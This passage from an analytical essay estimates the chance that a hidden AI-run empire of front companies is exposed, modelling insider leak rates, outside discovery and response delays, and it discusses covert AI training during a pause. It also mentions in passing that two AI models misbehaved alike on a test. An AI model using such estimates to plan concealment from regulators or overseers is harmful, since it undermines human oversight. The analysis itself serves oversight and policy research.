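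Cutting staff doesn't make outsiders less likely to discover the secret, and AI may make them more likely to, because banks, auditors and journalists will have it too. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared human financial advisers with seven AI models when an investor was keen on a fraudulent investment. Under pressure, the humans held back warnings in 16% to 26% of high-risk cases, while the models almost never did. The study concerned fraud rather than hidden owners, but any secret would be harder to keep if an outsider's AI kept raising an awkward point.

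Replacing staff with AI also adds risks. The model may disclose something itself, and its provider may have a copy of everything it wrote. Companies that use the same model may also behave alike, just as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 misbehaved in the same way on the same test. If dozens of supposedly unrelated companies made the same strange mistake in one week, somebody might ask what connected them.

The few remaining insiders would each know more. A bookkeeper at an ordinary front company might see some odd payments, but the administrator of an AI that ran every company could reveal the entire empire and, like Snowden, prove it with documents.

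On the other hand, a sole insider has no accomplice who might confess first. Unlike the lawyer and the nominee director in the earlier example, this person wouldn't rush to confess when the risk of exposure was low. The owner would have less to fear from them at such times, but could hardly risk dismissing them.

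## A worked estimate of headcount and leak risk

A hidden group of 60 companies might have about 90 people who know at least part of its secret, and a 27% to 38% chance of exposure within four years. Both estimates come from multiplying guesses together, and other guesses that are about as defensible put the chance of exposure as low as 16% or as high as 99%. The exercise mainly shows which guesses matter. The number of people who know everything matters less than one might expect.

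### Three invented empires

These three empires are illustrations, not forecasts. The years are how long each one has to stay hidden.

| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 | 60 | 600 |
| Countries | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Years | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Full-knowledge insiders | 3 | 12 | 40 |
| Partial-knowledge insiders | 6 | 80 | 800 |
| Unwitting workers | 50 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Everyone | 59 | 692 | 6,840 |

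The insiders who know the whole secret are the people who control the AI, the people who keep it running, and a few trusted coordinators. Forty may be too many, since Crypto AG, Madoff's firm and Wirecard each probably never had more than 20 such people inside the business at once.

Ten unwitting workers per company would suit online businesses but not factories or data centres, and the figure leaves out contractors.

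The partial-knowledge insiders are mostly outside professionals:

| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee directors | 1 | 12 | 120 |
| Lawyers | 1 | 16 | 150 |
| Accountants | 1 | 16 | 150 |
| Bankers | 1 | 16 | 150 |
| Managers | 2 | 20 | 230 |
| Total | 6 | 80 | 800 |

Each nominee serves five companies. The middle empire has two lawyers, two accountants and two bankers in each country, and the large one has five of each. There is roughly one manager for every three companies, and these managers include the people identified to the banks as control persons.

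Five companies per nominee is a low number for professionals, some of whom have served hundreds.

### The risk of a leak

The leak formula uses a leak rate for each kind of insider. The lowest of the three, 0.000004 per person per year, is Grimes's best case for conspirators. The middle one, 0.001, is roughly what the American fraud cases imply if about 20 employees knew of each fraud. The highest, 0.01, is for people who are bad at keeping secrets.

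Partial-knowledge insiders get a tenth of each rate because they have less to tell. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers weak support for treating them differently. In its random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of well-known cases, at least 90% understood the general scope of the wrongdoing they reported. Some may have known less at first and then looked for the rest, so a tenth is still a guess.

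In the middle empire, 80 people who each leak at a tenth of the rate of a full-knowledge insider add as much risk as eight such insiders. Adding the 12 actual insiders gives the equivalent of 20 over four years, or 80 person-years. At a rate of 0.001 leaks per person-year, the expected number of leaks is 0.08, which means a 7.7% chance of at least one.

| Leak rate of a full-knowledge insider | Small | Middle | Large |
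|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 8% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 55% | 99.9% |

As the empire grows, the main source of leak risk shifts from the three people at the centre, who account for 83% of it in the small empire, to the 800 people at the edges, who account for two thirds of it in the large one.

The large empire's secret almost certainly leaks at the highest of the three rates and almost certainly doesn't at the lowest. Someone who thinks the three rates are equally likely should put the leak risk at 51%, the average of the three results. Averaging the rates first gives 93%, which is too high.

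The table leaves out unwitting workers, which could be serious. If they leak at Grimes's lowest rate, which he calculated from whole workforces, they raise the large empire's risk only from 51% to 58%. But Pav Gill was an ordinary Wirecard employee when he heard about the faked contracts. Wirecard's 5,800 staff worked through about five years of the fraud, so there was one damaging leak, his, in at most 29,000 person-years. At that rate, unwitting workers would raise the large empire's risk to 86% and the middle one's from 8% to 15%.

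One famous case is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Gill also had forged contracts to find, while the staff of an honest front company would have less to discover. Still, as in the earlier cases, most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied hadn't taken part in the wrongdoing, and only 20% to 33% were complicit.

### Adding discovery by outsiders

Suppose first that outsiders discover the empire at a rate of 0.1 per year, whatever its size. This is the top of the range estimated for outsiders exposing fraud at a large listed company. With a leak rate of 0.001, the total risk becomes 19% for the small empire, 38% for the middle one and 73% for the large one.

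On these figures, outsiders are the main danger to the small and middle empires. Even with no leaks, the small one would face an 18% risk and the middle one 33%. In the large empire, insiders contribute slightly more than outsiders, 0.12 per year against 0.1.

A single rate can't be right for all three sizes, because 600 companies give a curious bank or journalist many more places to start than five do. It is better to estimate the risk per company. The earlier estimate for an honest private company with a hidden owner was 0.004 to 0.02 discoveries per year. If we take 0.01 and assume that one discovery in ten leads to the rest of the group, each company adds 0.001 per year to the risk of exposing the whole empire.

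| What can expose the empire | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks only | 0.7% | 8% | 51% |
| Leaks, and outsiders at 0.1 per year for any size | 19% | 38% | 73% |
| Leaks, and outsiders at 0.001 per year for each company | 1.7% | 27% | 99% |

The last row is more believable for the small empire. Five honest companies with a secret owner could very plausibly go unnoticed for two years, so 19% is much too high an estimate of their risk of exposure. The last row also changes the result for the large empire, where outsiders become five times as dangerous as insiders.

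The 99% figure is less reliable because it assumes that a discovery anywhere can expose the whole empire. An investigator in one country might find 20 connected companies, close the case and never learn of the other 580.

The number of companies and the length of time both increase across the columns. Five companies hiding for six years instead of two would have a 5% risk of exposure, while 600 companies hiding for only two years would have a 76% risk. The number of companies therefore raises the risk more than the length of time does.

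### Which guess matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the middle empire, starting from the 38% risk in the second row above.

| Assumption | Low value | Risk | High value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside discovery rate for the whole group | 0.024 | 16% | 1.2 | 99% |
| Leak rate of full-knowledge insiders | 0.000004 | 33% | 0.01 | 70% |
| Years in hiding | 2 | 21% | 8 | 62% |
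| Leak rate of partial-knowledge insiders, compared with full | Zero | 36% | The same | 54% |
| Number of full-knowledge insiders | None | 35% | 24 | 41% |

The outside discovery rate matters most. Its low value is based on 0.004 discoveries per company per year, with one in ten exposing the group. Its high value is based on 0.02 discoveries per company per year, with every one exposing the group. Nobody has measured either number for hidden ownership.

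The number of full-knowledge insiders affects the risk least. Removing all 12, as people imagine when they say AI will let someone do without human accomplices, lowers the risk by three percentage points. The effect would be larger if insiders were careless: at a leak rate of 0.01, removing them lowers the risk from 70% to 51%.

The best way to improve the checks seems to be raising the chance that one discovery leads to the others. Increasing it from one in ten to one in two, with everything else as in the per-company estimate, takes the middle empire's risk from 27% to 72%. This requires somebody to compare records that banks, registries and tax offices already hold, but no extra whistleblowers or discoveries.

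The calculation also assumes that each empire starts at full size. One that grew steadily from nothing to 60 companies over four years would have half as many company-years and person-years in which something could go wrong, and its risk would fall from 27% to about 15%. Former insiders would raise the risk, because they still know the secret. Modeling a growing group instead of a fixed one can change the result considerably. In Grimes's 2021 paper on COVID theories, a conspiracy of public health bodies alone would take 171 weeks to reach an even chance of exposure. Adding the growing number of researchers who published on the disease cut that to 50 weeks.

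### If most professionals know nothing

Eighty may be too high an estimate of the partial-knowledge insiders in the middle empire, because professionals often know very little about the companies they serve. Suppose all the nominees and managers realise that someone is hiding the owner, but only one in five of the lawyers, accountants and bankers does.

This would leave 42 partial-knowledge insiders in the middle empire and 440 in the large one. At a leak rate of 0.001, leak risk falls from 8% to 6% in the middle empire and from 51% to 40% in the large one. When the risk from outsiders is included at 0.1 per year, the totals fall from 38% to 37% and from 73% to 67%.

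Even these small reductions are probably too large, because a banker who suspects nothing today still has the account records and may become suspicious later.

Another correction lowers the estimated risk more. The calculation counts any leak as the end of the empire, but a nominee who talks can expose only the five companies on whose boards they sit. If one in ten leaks from insiders with partial knowledge exposes the rest of the group, the risk of the whole empire being exposed falls from 51% to 25% for the large empire and from 8% to 5% for the middle one.

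### Other people's estimates

Nobody appears to have published an estimate for a covert AI business that includes a headcount, a leak rate and a rate of outside discovery. The nearest model is Grimes's, which deliberately leaves out discovery by outsiders. He concludes that secrets probably last because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet. At his best-case leak rate, the large empire's 840 insiders would probably all keep quiet for six years. At a discovery rate of 0.1 per year, outsiders would still have a 45% chance of finding the empire in that time.

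Researchers have looked at similar problems in secret AI projects, usually those run by governments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check whether a country is cheating on an AI agreement. One is a whistleblower programme, which they consider relatively simple and ready to use. They call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices". These are the two insider quantities in the leak formula, but the paper gives no figure for either.

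The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, comes closer to a headcount in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The paper considers someone who secretly trains a model on small groups of chips scattered over many sites. This would require tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians would keep quiet.

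That is true, but a guarantee is a lot to ask for. Suppose there are 20,000 sites and one technician for every 20 sites, or 1,000 technicians. If each has a leak rate of 0.0001 per year, the same as the partial-knowledge insiders above, the chance that at least one reports the network is about 10% a year. At a rate of 0.001, it is 63%. The higher rate may be more realistic because the proposed treaty would offer rewards and legal protection to people who report, but the argument depends on that assumption.

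A rule can change the headcount. For example, MIRI tightened its proposed limit on unregistered chips, which would force a cheat to use five times as many sites. Under the earlier, looser limit, with a fifth as many technicians, the lower rate would have given only a 2% chance of a report each year.

The most detailed modelling covers chips rather than people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a plan for slowing AI development in which the United States and China track the world's AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. A comment under *additional research for plan a* quotes the group's estimate, made with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The post says that members of the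 team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. They at least have sales records to work from, while there are no comparable records of lawyers who can keep a secret.

### From a leak to a response in time

Most insider leaks have no effect. The Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Even if the project had employed its peak of 130,000 people for three years, that would be about one investigation for every 260 person-years, or 0.004 per person per year. This is roughly a thousand times Grimes's best-case rate. Yet the American public learned about the bomb only after the United States used it.

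A wartime government could censor newspapers, which a company can't. But the comparison suggests that 0.01 is a sensible rate for insiders saying something they shouldn't, and that the rate for disclosures that expose a secret is much lower. The middle rate of 0.001 comes from frauds that employees did expose, so it already excludes disclosures that failed to expose anything and needs no further reduction.

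Suppose that full-knowledge insiders talk at a rate of 0.01, partial-knowledge insiders at a tenth of that, and one disclosure in five convinces somebody who can act. That person also needs time to investigate, and a response is too late if it comes after the empire has finished hiding. The table leaves out discovery by outsiders.

| Chance that | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone talks | 7% | 55% | 99.9% |
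| Someone talks and the right person believes it | 1.4% | 15% | 76% |
| The same, and a response taking one year comes in time | 0.7% | 11% | 70% |
| The same, and a response taking five years comes in time | None | None | 21% |

Five years is not a pessimistic figure, since only the Glomar project, of the hidden businesses described earlier, ended much sooner than that after the first known warning. One in five may also be too hopeful, judging by the SEC's record with Madoff.

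In the cases collected by Beri and Baker, at least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of them first told someone inside the organisation, though more than 80% had gone outside it by their last report. In a covert empire, an internal report may only warn the owner, rather than start an inquiry as it might in an ordinary company. Where wrongdoing was continuing and its end date was known, it lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven, including the time before anyone spoke up.

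All 30 whistleblowers eventually succeeded, so we can't tell from this sample how many people gave up or were ignored. Even in this group, somewhere between 40% and 80% doubted that anyone would act.

How much a delay in responding matters depends on what the empire is for. If the aim is to be rich, a government that learns the truth in year seven can still freeze the accounts, as several did with the Prince Group. If the money is meant to pay for something else, such as a more capable AI, a response in year seven may come too late. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar point about AI companies, that if the secret has to last only a few months, even a true and well-documented warning may leave the public too little time to react.
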